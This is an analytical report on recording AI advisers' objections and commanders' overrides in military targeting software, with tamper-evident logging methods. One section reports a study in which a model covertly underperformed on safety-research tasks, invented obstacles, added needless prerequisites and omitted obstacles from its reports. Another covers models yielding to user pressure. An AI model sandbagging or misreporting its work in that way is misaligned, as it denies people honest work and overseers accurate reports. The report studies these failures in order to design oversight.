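# Recording AI Objections and Commanders' Overrides in Military Decision Systems

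## AI advice in military decisions and the case for recording it

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and proposes targets or courses of action to a human who decides. The United States runs one called the Maven Smart System across its military commands, Israel has used systems called Gospel and Lavender, Ukraine has Delta, and China is experimenting with its own. So far, armed forces have wanted this software mainly to find targets and ways to strike them. It could also warn a commander against a strike.

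An AI adviser is an AI system that gives a commander warnings, assessments or recommendations but cannot act on them itself. It may be one component of a larger decision-support system. One proposed safeguard applies when a commander proceeds despite an AI adviser's warning. The system would keep the warning in a log that reveals later changes, the commander would have to write down the reasons for proceeding, and inspectors outside the chain of command could read both.

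### From sensor data to an order

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines a decision-support system by six functions. The system takes in many kinds of data and organises them into one knowledge base. It generates information suited to each user's role, lets users build their own displays, and shares the knowledge base with other authorised people. It also automates some of the steps that follow a decision and connects directly to existing military systems, so users do not have to retype coordinates.

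Maven, which the software company Palantir develops for the Pentagon, shows how this works in practice. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system handles a target. In 2024 the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone pictures and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. Human analysts are responsible for checking these identifications. A user can then select a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, listing the time to strike, distance and fuel needed for each. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

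Maven later added large language models, starting with Anthropic's Claude. According to CSIS, such models let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and help them develop possible courses of action. Accounts differ on whether Claude helps choose targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on that helps other modules work together and does not directly make targeting recommendations. Unnamed sources told The Washington Post that Maven with Claude proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, an account repeated in Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since the Post's sources were describing the two systems together.

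Quite a few people stand between the yellow box and the explosion. Defense One sets out the usual order of work:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools.
3. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets to munitions.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of different strikes.
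5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff turn the plan into orders for the units that will carry it out.

The software's operators may belong to any of these staffs. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example in which the operator is a targeting analyst. The analyst picks a target from a ranked list and asks for strike options. New intelligence then suggests that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks again, this time allowing only weapons already in the area. The system offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a new estimate of the harm to civilians. An officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer then have to weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added risk, relying only on information that came through the software.

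A nomination is a target that has been proposed for attack and awaits the commander's decision. In the standard American cycle for planned air strikes, which takes 72 hours, developing and nominating targets takes about 24 hours and ends 36 hours before the strikes begin. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that staffs have done most of this work in spreadsheets and slides, and that the copies stop matching as people update them separately. An officer with an old copy may still be planning to hit a building that colleagues have since moved to the no-strike list. A single shared system would remove much of that danger, which is a good reason to have one. The 72-hour cycle also leaves time for an objection to change the plan. Targets that turn up unexpectedly go through a faster process, which leaves much less time to raise doubts.

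### The scale of use in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the Pentagon named Operation Epic Fury. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, gave the first official confirmation that American forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the war, according to TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*. Cooper did not name any systems, and said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

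Other officials have since named Maven and given figures for its use. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) covers a September conference where one senior Pentagon official said the system had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Defense officials also say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves.

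Some of the best-known figures have weaker support, including the most common one, that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a serving US Air Force officer, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, gives that number as reported and takes the 13,000 from a CENTCOM fact sheet. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, whose findings GZERO Media (2026) summarised, says that language models raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. The official total works out at about 340 strikes a day, so if Manson's figure is right, the software could process nearly fifteen times as many targets as the military was hitting, and something else (munitions, aircraft, perhaps people) limited the number of strikes.

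The word "helped" is also vague, because the official figures do not show how many of the 13,000 targets the software proposed, how many it only organized, or how many nominations people rejected. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war when Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) appeared in April.

The system's effect on staffing may matter as much as the strike counts. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, found that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises with about 20 staff, matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target, or one every 3.6 seconds across the force. Most of the 2,000 people in the earlier cell were presumably moving data around, but any of them might also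 have noticed that a picture looked old.

### Why advice is different from autonomy

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a further human decision. A decision-support system leaves that decision to a person, and the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think this exclusion rests on a mistake, because the software has already structured the decision before the person makes it.

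A commander looking at a ranked list sees the top entries first. A collateral damage estimate is a single number, and the age of the photograph behind it may be three clicks away or not shown at all. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, add that turning a judgement full of context into a score gives it an air of authority, which encourages people to defer to it, and that speed makes this worse. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target. Automation bias is the habit of over-relying on a computer's answer. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a version that seems especially likely in a headquarters, in which officers trained to double-check their information stop doing so because they assume the system already cross-checks everything.

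CSIS, by contrast, maintains that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour. Its evidence, such as the exercise results of the 18th Airborne Corps, is mostly about productivity and gives little indication of how often the faster process gets a target wrong. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that a good system makes double-checking easier in principle, and they expect the net effect on civilians to depend on how well military and political leaders implement and oversee it, which seems a fair reading of the public evidence. The case for keeping a record holds whether the software improves a commander's judgement or distorts it, because someone should know when useful warnings go unheeded, and investigators will need to see what was on the screen if the software misled the commander.

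### An objection that leaves no trace

A senior officer who thinks an order is wrong can leave a lasting record of the disagreement by resigning, testifying to a legislature or a court, or keeping notes. Even an officer who obeys and says nothing more remains a witness whom an investigator can question years later.

An AI adviser that objects and then complies has none of these. Its warning is text on a screen, which may be lost when the session ends unless someone has arranged to store it. An investigator can't simply ask the software again, because by then the data have changed and engineers have updated the system. The model may also no longer be in use. In early 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of use, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, so an inquiry that opens a year after a strike could find a different company's model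 in its place.

People's warnings also get lost. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that before the American strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, an analyst's 2019 remark about changes at the site was stored in a tool with no link to the targeting database. But in that case there was at least an analyst whose remark investigators could find.

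Military AI systems have perhaps rarely objected to anything so far. An objection here is a statement by the AI adviser, made before a specific decision takes effect, that the decision should not go ahead as planned, with the reason given. CSIS lists six baseline capabilities for Maven, and objecting is not among them. The closest example on public record is a set of tools that Palantir reportedly built after Minab to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that could disqualify it. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* mentions them briefly. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that militaries don't get such features because they rarely ask for them. Lewis also thought that the biggest risk lay in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards,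 more than in whether a human or a machine gave it.

### The three parts of the safeguard

Others have proposed related measures. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI targeting, and to keep logs that auditors can read. In an earlier report on decision-support systems, CSET recommended that military units appoint a responsible AI officer to document errors and harms. The safeguard in this report is narrower. It applies in full only at an override, which is an authorised human's decision to proceed against a recorded objection.

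The first part is a durable objection. The system records the warning when the adviser gives it, in a tamper-evident log, which lets a reader detect a changed or deleted entry even if it cannot prevent the change. The record shows what the commander was told and when. This keeps a staff from softening a warning without detection after a strike has gone badly. It also protects the commander from critics who later claim that the warning was plainer than it was.

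An objection alone gives only one side, so the second part is a written justification, in which commanders who override the software must give their reasons under their own names. A commander may know things the software doesn't, such as what a scout saw an hour ago, and can record them there. Having to write the justification should also make commanders briefly consider the grounds for the objection, though a hurried commander may well type a few empty words.

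Someone also has to read these records. If they stay inside the chain of command, their only readers are the commander's superiors and subordinates, who may have their own reasons not to open them. Outside review gives access to an official such as an inspector general, who audits and investigates an organisation with some independence, though how much varies by office. An outside reviewer can examine a single strike, or compare hundreds of overrides and notice a unit that pastes the same sentence into every record or an AI adviser whose objections are nearly always wrong.

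The commander keeps the authority to overrule the AI adviser because advisers will often be mistaken. CSET warns that language models can present false information confidently and invent justifications for it. Commanders would have to justify each override in writing, so the added paperwork depends on how often the adviser objects. If it objected to one target in twenty at the average pace of the Iran campaign, and commanders overrode every objection, they would write about 17 justifications a day.

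### A fictional case: the warehouse

Suppose that during an air campaign an analyst nominates a warehouse where, according to intelligence reports, the enemy stores rocket parts. The warehouse goes onto the next day's target list. The AI adviser objects because the newest image of the site is three years old and a school may have opened next door since then. The commander reads the objection with the legal adviser present and proceeds with the strike.

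Nobody in the room knows whether there is a school. The AI's advice is only that there may be one, and the commander has to decide on that basis.

With the safeguard, this decision produces an override record, a set of linked entries containing the AI's objection, what the commander was shown, the decision, and the written justification. Without the safeguard, the file on the strike might contain only the nomination, the legal advice, and the order to attack.

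## What counts as an objection by an AI

The AI adviser's warning about the warehouse was an objection because it concerned one strike, it came before the strike, the commander read it, and it gave a reason that anyone with access to the imagery could check. Decision-support software also produces other output that sounds doubtful or negative, and most of it shouldn't require anyone to write a justification. The definition of an objection needs to be narrow enough that commanders don't spend too much time writing justifications, but broad enough that someone has to answer every real warning.

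### The four conditions

An objection must concern a specific decision. The adviser must identify the strike and the version of the plan, because a commander can only override advice about a decision he or she is making. The objection is to the strike as planned, so an adviser may accept the target but object to the hour or the size of the bomb. If the commander then moves the strike to three in the morning, when a school would be empty, he or she has met the objection and has no override to justify.

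An objection also has to come before the decision takes effect. A warning that arrives after the explosion may help investigators, but it is too late to stop the strike. For an air strike, the cut-off should be the last moment when someone can still call it off, which may be long after the commander approves it. In the 72-hour planning cycle, an AI adviser that receives a new image overnight could still object to a target approved the day before.

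The objection must reach the person deciding. The analyst's remark about the school site in Minab did not. An AI adviser's warning could fail in the same way if it appears only on the screen of a junior analyst, who closes the window. The system should still store such a warning as evidence that delivery failed, but the commander has not overridden it. A sensible test of delivery is whether the warning was on the screen from which the commander approved the strike.

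Finally, the adviser must state a ground that someone can check. "The newest image is three years old" qualifies because the image has a date, but "This strike seems unwise" includes nothing to check. A legal ground can also qualify if the adviser names the rule and the facts that bring the strike under it. When the ground is checkable, the staff know what to do next (in this case, get a newer image), and the commander has something definite to answer. A reviewer can also judge the objection separately from the outcome. The adviser was right about the age of the image even if a drone later finds an empty lot beside the warehouse.

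This last condition can exclude correct warnings. Human analysts sometimes have hunches that they can't explain and that turn out to be right, and a model may likewise detect a real pattern that it can't describe. Excluding such warnings is probably the right choice, because a commander can only obey or ignore an unexplained "no". Language models can also make up reasons, so the stated ground may not be what produced the warning. But the staff can still check whether the image is three years old without knowing how the model works.

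### Outputs that look like objections

A confidence score is the most common of these. An image model might draw a box around a building and give 62% confidence that it is a weapons store. The number measures doubt about the label, not about whether to strike. Some doubt will always remain. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, compare it to a coin toss, where many throws can establish that the odds are even but not how the next throw will land. If any doubt counted as an objection, every nomination would have one. However, a programmer can write a rule that makes the adviser object when, for example, confidence is below 70% and the newest image is more than a year old. The adviser then gives the score and the image's date as the grounds for its objection.

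Averaging scores can also hide an objection. Suppose six components of a system each rate a strike out of ten. Five give it a 9, and the one that checks the age of the imagery gives it a 2. The average is 7.8, so the target stays near the top of the list and the commander never learns that one component found a serious problem. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, examined this problem outside the military. They had six language-model evaluators judge six technical proposals and compared several ways of combining the verdicts, from weighted averaging to giving every evaluator a veto. The more a rule protected objections from being outvoted, the fewer proposals it accepted. A single run with six proposals is very little evidence, but averaging can hide a low score regardless of that result. The override record keeps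 the objection visible whatever the other scores are, and still lets the commander proceed.

Ranking an option lower does not count as objecting to it. If the software ranks three aircraft for a strike and the commander picks the second because the first is needed elsewhere, the commander has departed from a preference, but the software never advised against the second aircraft. It would have objected if it had marked that aircraft as one that nobody should use and explained why.

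General cautions, such as a reminder to verify all information, do not count as objections. The software attaches them to sound and flawed targets alike, so they do not help the commander tell the two apart.

Requested criticism is harder to classify. Probasco and colleagues list "red-teaming" of plans and intelligence findings, which means deliberately looking for their weaknesses, among the uses that governments and companies have proposed for this software. They also describe REASON, a US intelligence research programme meant to challenge analysts' conclusions. Such tools could supply good grounds for objections. But a model asked for five weaknesses in a strike plan will usually list five, even if the plan is good. The list becomes an objection only if the model also concludes that the strike should not go ahead as planned.

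An adviser that just refuses to calculate a blast radius withdraws its own help, and the commander can get the figure from a weaponeer. It has given no view about the strike and no reason. If the adviser adds that it is refusing because the building is on the no-strike list, the message also contains an objection, and the system should record it as one.

Software can't reliably sort free-form chat into these categories after the fact. It would be better to give the adviser a short form with fields for the strike, the advice against it, the reason for that advice, and what would resolve the concern. Only a completed form would count as an objection.

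### The chatbot and the boat strike

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a site that gives military staff access to commercial chatbots, starting with a version of Google's Gemini. Straight Arrow News' *The military’s new AI says ‘hypothetical’ boat strike scenario ‘unambiguously illegal’* reported on a screenshot that appeared on Reddit almost immediately after the launch. The user had asked the chatbot to pretend that the user was a commander who had ordered a missile strike on a suspected drug boat and then a second missile to kill two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The chatbot answered that several of these actions would clearly violate Pentagon policy and the laws of armed conflict, and it called the order to kill the survivors "unambiguously illegal".

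The scenario closely resembled a real American operation on 2 September 2025, in which a second strike killed two men who had survived the first. But the chatbot had no information from that operation, only a few sentences from a user who had said they were made up. Wilkins therefore goes too far in *Hegseth’s New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike* by treating the answer as the Pentagon's own software condemning the operation.

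The answer fails three of the four conditions. No one was about to make the decision it described, the real strike was already three months old, and nothing suggests that the answer reached the officer responsible, who was Admiral Frank Bradley according to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. It does much better on the fourth condition, the ground for the objection, because a military lawyer could look up the rules on survivors at sea and check the chatbot's reading of them. Even so, the user had supplied all the facts. In a real case people might dispute whether the men in the water were still part of the fight, but the user's phrase about clinging to wreckage had already more or less settled that.

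The evidence that the exchange took place is fairly weak but not worthless. It consists of the screenshot and one anonymous military source, who tried a similar prompt for Straight Arrow News and got a similar answer. The site was also the wrong place to seek advice on a live operation. Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that it is cleared for controlled unclassified information, a level below secret strike plans.

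The same words would have counted as an objection only if the chatbot had been connected to the operation and its answer had reached the admiral after the first missile and before the second.

### How people put dissent on record

American law protects disagreement at the top of the armed forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff are mostly the heads of the military services, and their chairman is the president's principal military adviser. Under section 151(d) of the U.S. Code's *Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2024) chapter, any other member who disagrees with the chairman's advice may submit a contrary opinion. The chairman must present that opinion to the president, or to whichever senior official or council is receiving the advice, at the same time as his own advice.

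The statute sets no form for an officer's dissent and does not require reasons. Nobody has to answer the dissent, and the president can hear both views and choose one without explaining why. The law does guarantee that the dissent is delivered, but dissenters can't use this to stall, because the chairman must have procedures to prevent undue delay to his own advice.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, asks much more of a dissenter. Under a directive from the NRC (2023), an employee or contractor who disagrees with an established agency position can file what the agency calls a differing professional opinion. The form requires:

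- a summary of the agency's position and where to find it
- the dissenter's own view and how it differs
- its significance for safety or security
- the likely consequences if the agency doesn't adopt it
- proposed alternatives
- the documents that the argument relies on

The dissenter also rates the urgency, safety significance and complexity of the issue as high, medium or low.

A panel, normally of three people, then reviews the case. The chair cannot be the dissenter's immediate supervisor or that supervisor's boss, and the dissenter may suggest names for one of the seats. The panel's report doesn't bind the senior manager who decides the case, but that manager must send the dissenter a written decision that gives reasons in enough detail for an outsider to follow. The dissenter can appeal to the agency's top executive or to the commission itself, but meanwhile must still do the work the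 disputed decision requires. The agency keeps the file for 30 years.

The directive also tells panels to disregard the dissenter's qualifications and possible motives. That would be a good rule for AI objections, since nobody can cross-examine a model about its motives. In the NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), for example, the panel ruled separately on each of the dissenter's numbered grounds. On one, it could not understand why agency staff had accepted a plant operator's review of how far a problem extended, and it found the complaint substantiated. The panel could reach that finding because the complaint identified a specific weakness in a specific report.

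Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) file a differing professional opinion after the agency has taken a position, which is too late to serve as a model for objecting to a strike. The NRC has a separate procedure for documents still under review, called non-concurrence, a term US Army staffs also use for a related practice. One NRC staff paper that asked the commission to approve changes to reactor inspections included an employee's non-concurrence and the manager's response. The commissioners had the disagreement in front of them when they decided, much as a commander would have an AI adviser's objection.

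The process is too slow for targeting, though. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that non-concurrences have historically taken 59 business days. The agency now aims for 11 to 15, and two trials averaged 7.5, which is still longer than the whole planning cycle for an air strike. An AI adviser could object in the same form, but the commander would need to answer within hours or minutes.

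### Whether the adviser would object twice

An officer who dissents will normally hold the same view the next day and can explain any change of mind, but a language model may give different advice when a user rephrases the question, pushes back, or asks again. The commander's staff write the questions, so the way they question the model may affect whether it objects.

The wording of a request may affect whether an AI objects to it. The best recent evidence is indirect and comes from *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026 about its GPT-6 Astra model. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news account, researchers prepared pairs of coding tasks with the same underlying code. They changed only the names of variables and functions, the comments and the documentation, so that one version looked like research on AI safety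 and the other like research on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. If labels can affect a model's work that much, they could plausibly change whether it objects to a strike. A staff that calls the building "the rocket store" may get a different answer from one that calls it "a warehouse in a residential street". Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a military system, though one would be cheap to run.

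User pressure is a related problem, because models can tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in summer 2025, and *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) includes sycophancy among the faults Anthropic tested for. In its own report on the exercise, OpenAI said that its newer GPT-5 had improved substantially on sycophancy. Those models are now old, and progress on flattery in ordinary conversation doesn't show how an AI adviser would respond to an impatient colonel.

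Suppose the commander replies to the warehouse objection with "We've already looked at that," and the adviser drops it. The adviser has behaved well if the staff have a new image, but has given way to pressure if they don't. The original objection should therefore stay on record even after the adviser withdraws it, along with whatever the user typed in between.

Whether an adviser objects can also depend on chance. Suppose an adviser would object to a particular flawed strike four times out of five, with each attempt independent of the others. A staff officer who wants an answer with no objection and asks three times has a 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, chance of getting at least one. The remedy is a rule that one objection stands until someone supplies new information that addresses the reason for it. Before deployment, testers could also put the same cases to the adviser many times in different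 words and publish how often its advice changes.

### Disagreement that leaves nothing to log

Instability at least produces some objections. The main finding of OpenAI's study is a bigger problem for a safeguard that relies on recording objections, because the model did worse work without telling anyone. According to the passages quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI's researchers had noticed the model adding needless prerequisites, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by AI models made no progress for days until the researcher switched to a different model.

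Open refusals explained little of the six-point gap. IT之家 reports that the gap was still 5 points after the researchers removed those refusals, and 4.7 points after they also removed cases in which the model's written reasoning showed a decision to hold back. It shrank to 0.75 points only when they removed every case in which the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is excessive caution, and found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety research.

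An AI adviser with the same habit might respond to the warehouse nomination by offering two poor strike options when five good ones were available, or by reporting that munitions data were missing. The commander might then drop the strike, or carry out a worse one, without learning that the AI had a concern. The log would show only an ordinary, somewhat weak answer. Storing the model's written reasoning would be of limited help, because most of the gap remained even when that reasoning showed no decision to hold back.

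This is more worrying for military use because telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, and a responsible developer would give a targeting adviser that same instruction. The problem also persists in newer models. Citing OpenAI's own safety document, thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

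All this evidence comes from coding and office-style tasks and may not carry over to targeting. But the safeguard depends on the adviser voicing its disagreement, so someone has to test separately whether it does. A tester could adapt OpenAI's paired tasks by giving the adviser two planning problems that differ only in how troubling they sound, then comparing the quality of the work. According to IT之家, one automatic grader used to train the model somewhat favoured quiet underperformance over both open refusal and full completion, although OpenAI could not establish that this caused the behaviour. A developer of an AI adviser would want graders that instead favour an open objection followed by honest work.

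### How often the adviser should object

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedures for differing views handle about ten cases a year or fewer. Filing a differing view takes effort and perhaps some courage, so people tend to do it only for things they care about. An AI adviser can object without either, so someone has to decide how much doubt counts as an objection.

In a hypothetical example, an AI adviser reviews 1,000 target nominations, of which 20 have a serious flaw, such as a school next door. The adviser objects to 80% of the flawed nominations and 5% of the sound ones. These rates are invented, since no armed force appears to have published real ones. At these rates, the adviser objects to 16 flawed nominations and misses four. It also objects to 49 of the 980 sound nominations, so about one in four of its 65 objections is correct.

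An objection from the adviser raises the chance that a nomination is flawed from 2% to about 25%. Because about three in four objections are still false alarms, a commander who has just seen three in a row prove unfounded may stop reading the next one closely. But few commanders would knowingly approve a strike with a one-in-four chance of a serious flaw if a new image could settle the matter in an hour.

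Requiring stronger evidence before the adviser objects would reduce false alarms but let more flawed targets through. The table compares the original setting with a looser and a stricter one, again using invented rates.

| Setting | Objects to flawed targets | Objects to sound targets | Correct objections | Mistaken objections | Share correct | Flawed targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
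| Loose | 95% | 20% | 19 | 196 | 9% | 1 |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% | 4 |
| Strict | 60% | 1% | 12 | about 10 | 55% | 8 |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one spares the staff about 39 mistaken objections but lets four more flawed targets through. If each mistaken objection takes ten minutes to resolve, the staff save six and a half hours. A thousand strikes took about three days at the average pace of the Iran campaign, so that is roughly two hours a day. Four strikes on places like schools seem far worse than two extra hours of work a day. On these numbers the middle setting is clearly better, provided commanders keep reading the objections. If the false alarms lead them to ignore half of the correct objections, the middle setting in effect catches only eight flawed targets, and the strict setting, which catches twelve, looks better.

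There is a weaker case for the loose setting. It catches three more flawed targets than the middle setting but raises 147 more false alarms, which take about 25 hours to check. An armed force could vary the setting by situation, using a looser one for planned strikes in cities and a stricter one for troops under fire who have no time to check anything.

The share of objections that are correct also depends on the quality of the nominations. If *p* is the fraction of nominations that are flawed, *s* the fraction of flawed ones that draw an objection and *f* the fraction of sound ones that do, the share of objections that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Suppose better intelligence work cuts the number of flawed nominations from 20 to 10 and the adviser performs as before. Only about one objection in seven is then correct. An inspector who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude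 that the adviser had got worse and recommend a stricter setting. Whoever controls the setting could also retune the model to object less, so a reviewer needs to know the setting and the date of every change to it.

The lack of an objection also affects how a commander sees a target. At the middle setting, the adviser does not object to 935 nominations, and four of those are flawed, or about one in 234. That is much better than the original rate of one in 50, but it does not mean the target has been cleared. The rate also holds only if the adviser's errors are independent of those made by the people and software that nominated the target. If they all rely on the same outdated database, the adviser may miss the same flaws they did.

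## How a log is made tamper-evident

When a commander overrides the AI adviser's objection, the system has to store both the objection and the override in a form that an inspector can trust years later. This is hard because whoever runs the log may work for the commander whose decisions it describes. Cryptographers have worked since about 1990 on ways to expose tampering, even by the people who run the log.

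### What goes into the record

The table fills in an override record for the warehouse strike.

| Field | Content in the warehouse case |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The adviser's exact build and settings, including how readily it objects |
| Input data and their age | Hashes of the intelligence reports and the image, with the image's date |
| Prompt | Everything the staff typed, including earlier attempts, and the adviser's standing instructions |
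| Full objection | The adviser's completed form, word for word |
| Screen display | A picture of what the commander saw when deciding |
| Time | When the adviser objected, when the objection reached the screen and when the commander decided |
| Decision | Proceed as planned |
| Signatory | The commander's digital signature, tied to this one strike |
| Written justification | The commander's reasons |

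The screen needs its own field because the text of an objection doesn't show whether the commander had to scroll down to find it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) designed a similar record for autonomous AI agents, and it also stores the exact approval prompt that the human saw. They want approvals to be cryptographically signed, since anyone can type a name into a text box. They leave out the model's private reasoning, partly because some AI companies' contracts may forbid logging it. An override record can leave it out too with little loss, because the objection already includes a ground that someone can check.

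The system should log the objection when the adviser makes it, and add the decision and the justification later as entries that point back to it. If the staff could assemble the whole record at the end of the day, they would already know how the strike had gone and could write the record to fit the outcome. Mih (2026) warns in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, a draft internet standard, that no later check can detect this.

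Recording the model itself is harder than recording its name, because a military may not want outsiders to see the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes one solution, in which secure hardware signs a statement that the approved model and prompt produced a particular answer. Outsiders can check the statement without seeing the model. The armed force still has to keep a copy of the model, because asking the adviser the same question again requires it.

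### Chaining the entries together

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data change at all. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 32-byte hash. A good hash function is quick to compute, yet nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. The software has to write each record in one fixed format, because even an extra space would change the hash.

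In a hash chain, every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If *e*ₙ is the content of entry *n*, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to", then the hash of entry *n* is

*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ ‖ *h*ₙ₋₁).

Suppose a day's log has eight entries and the warehouse objection is entry 3. The bomb hits a school, and that night someone changes "three years old" to "three months old". This changes entry 3's hash, which no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. The forger can replace the hash stored in entry 4, but that changes entry 4's own hash, which then doesn't match the one stored in entry 5, and so on to the end of the log. An inspector with a reliable copy of the eighth hash will notice an edit to any of the eight entries.

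The idea goes back to *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), which dealt with inventors who need to prove when they had an idea. Scientists used to rely on bound notebooks with numbered pages, because it is hard to slip a new page into one. Haber and Stornetta proposed a digital version in which a service stamps documents and includes part of each certificate in the next one. The inventor sends the service only a hash, so the document stays private.

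Checking a chain is slow, however. To connect entry 3 to a hash published at the end of the year, an inspector has to work through every entry in between. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated that proving one entry belongs to a chain of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data, compared with 3 kilobytes in their own design.

### Proving one entry with a tree

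The saving comes from a Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) had already moved from chains to trees for time-stamping. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then pairs up the results and repeats until one hash, the root, is left. With eight entries the tree looks like this:

```
                 root
              /        \
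           1-4          5-8
          /   \        /   \
       1-2    3-4    5-6    7-8
       / \    / \    / \    / \
      1   2  3   4  5   6  7   8
```

Suppose an inspector has the root and wants to confirm that the warehouse objection is in the log. The keeper, meaning whoever runs the log, hands over entry 3 and three hashes: those for entry 4, for the pair 1-2 and for the group 5-8. The inspector then does the following:

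1. Hash entry 3.
2. Join the result to the hash of entry 4 and hash again, which gives 3-4.
3. Join that to 1-2 and hash again, which gives 1-4.
4. Join that to 5-8 and hash again, which should give the root.

If the answer matches the root, the entry is in the log exactly as the inspector received it. Cryptographers call the three hashes an inclusion proof. The inspector learns only hashes of the other seven entries, which is useful when those entries record secret strikes.

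Every doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of eight entries (2³) needs three hashes, and a log of a million (slightly less than 2²⁰) needs about twenty, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

The inspector can also use the tree to check that the keeper has only added entries to the end of the log. Suppose the log had four entries on Monday, when the inspector saved its root, and now has eight. Monday's root was the hash 1-4. The keeper supplies one more hash, 5-8, and the inspector joins the two, hashes them and compares the result with today's root. A match means the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. This is called a consistency proof, and it needs at most one more hash than an inclusion proof for a log of the same size.

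The largest public test of these ideas is Certificate Transparency, a system of open logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. Certificate companies sometimes issue a certificate to the wrong party, and the logs let website owners find out. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives exact rules for building the tree and both proofs. One rule adds a byte to the front of each entry before hashing it, and a different byte to the front of each pair of joined hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

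### What the keeper can still do

Both structures depend on the inspector having a genuine copy of the latest hash or root. If the only copy comes from the keeper, the keeper has several ways to cheat.

The simplest attack is to change entry 3 and recompute every hash after it. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 48 microseconds per entry for their recorder. At that rate, rebuilding a chain of 100,000 entries would take about five seconds. The new chain is valid, and nothing in it shows that an older one existed.

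The log's keeper can also delete the most recent entries. The remaining chain is still valid, so a log cut from 100 entries to 90 looks the same as one that only ever had 90. *BioFirewall* (2026), about software that screens genetic designs made by AI agents, describes the remedy, which is to keep the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere else. Some new software still lacks this safeguard. Negi and Beshane (2026) acknowledge that the chain in *PerceptFence*, their system for limiting what AI assistants see on a shared screen, can't reveal that final entries are missing.

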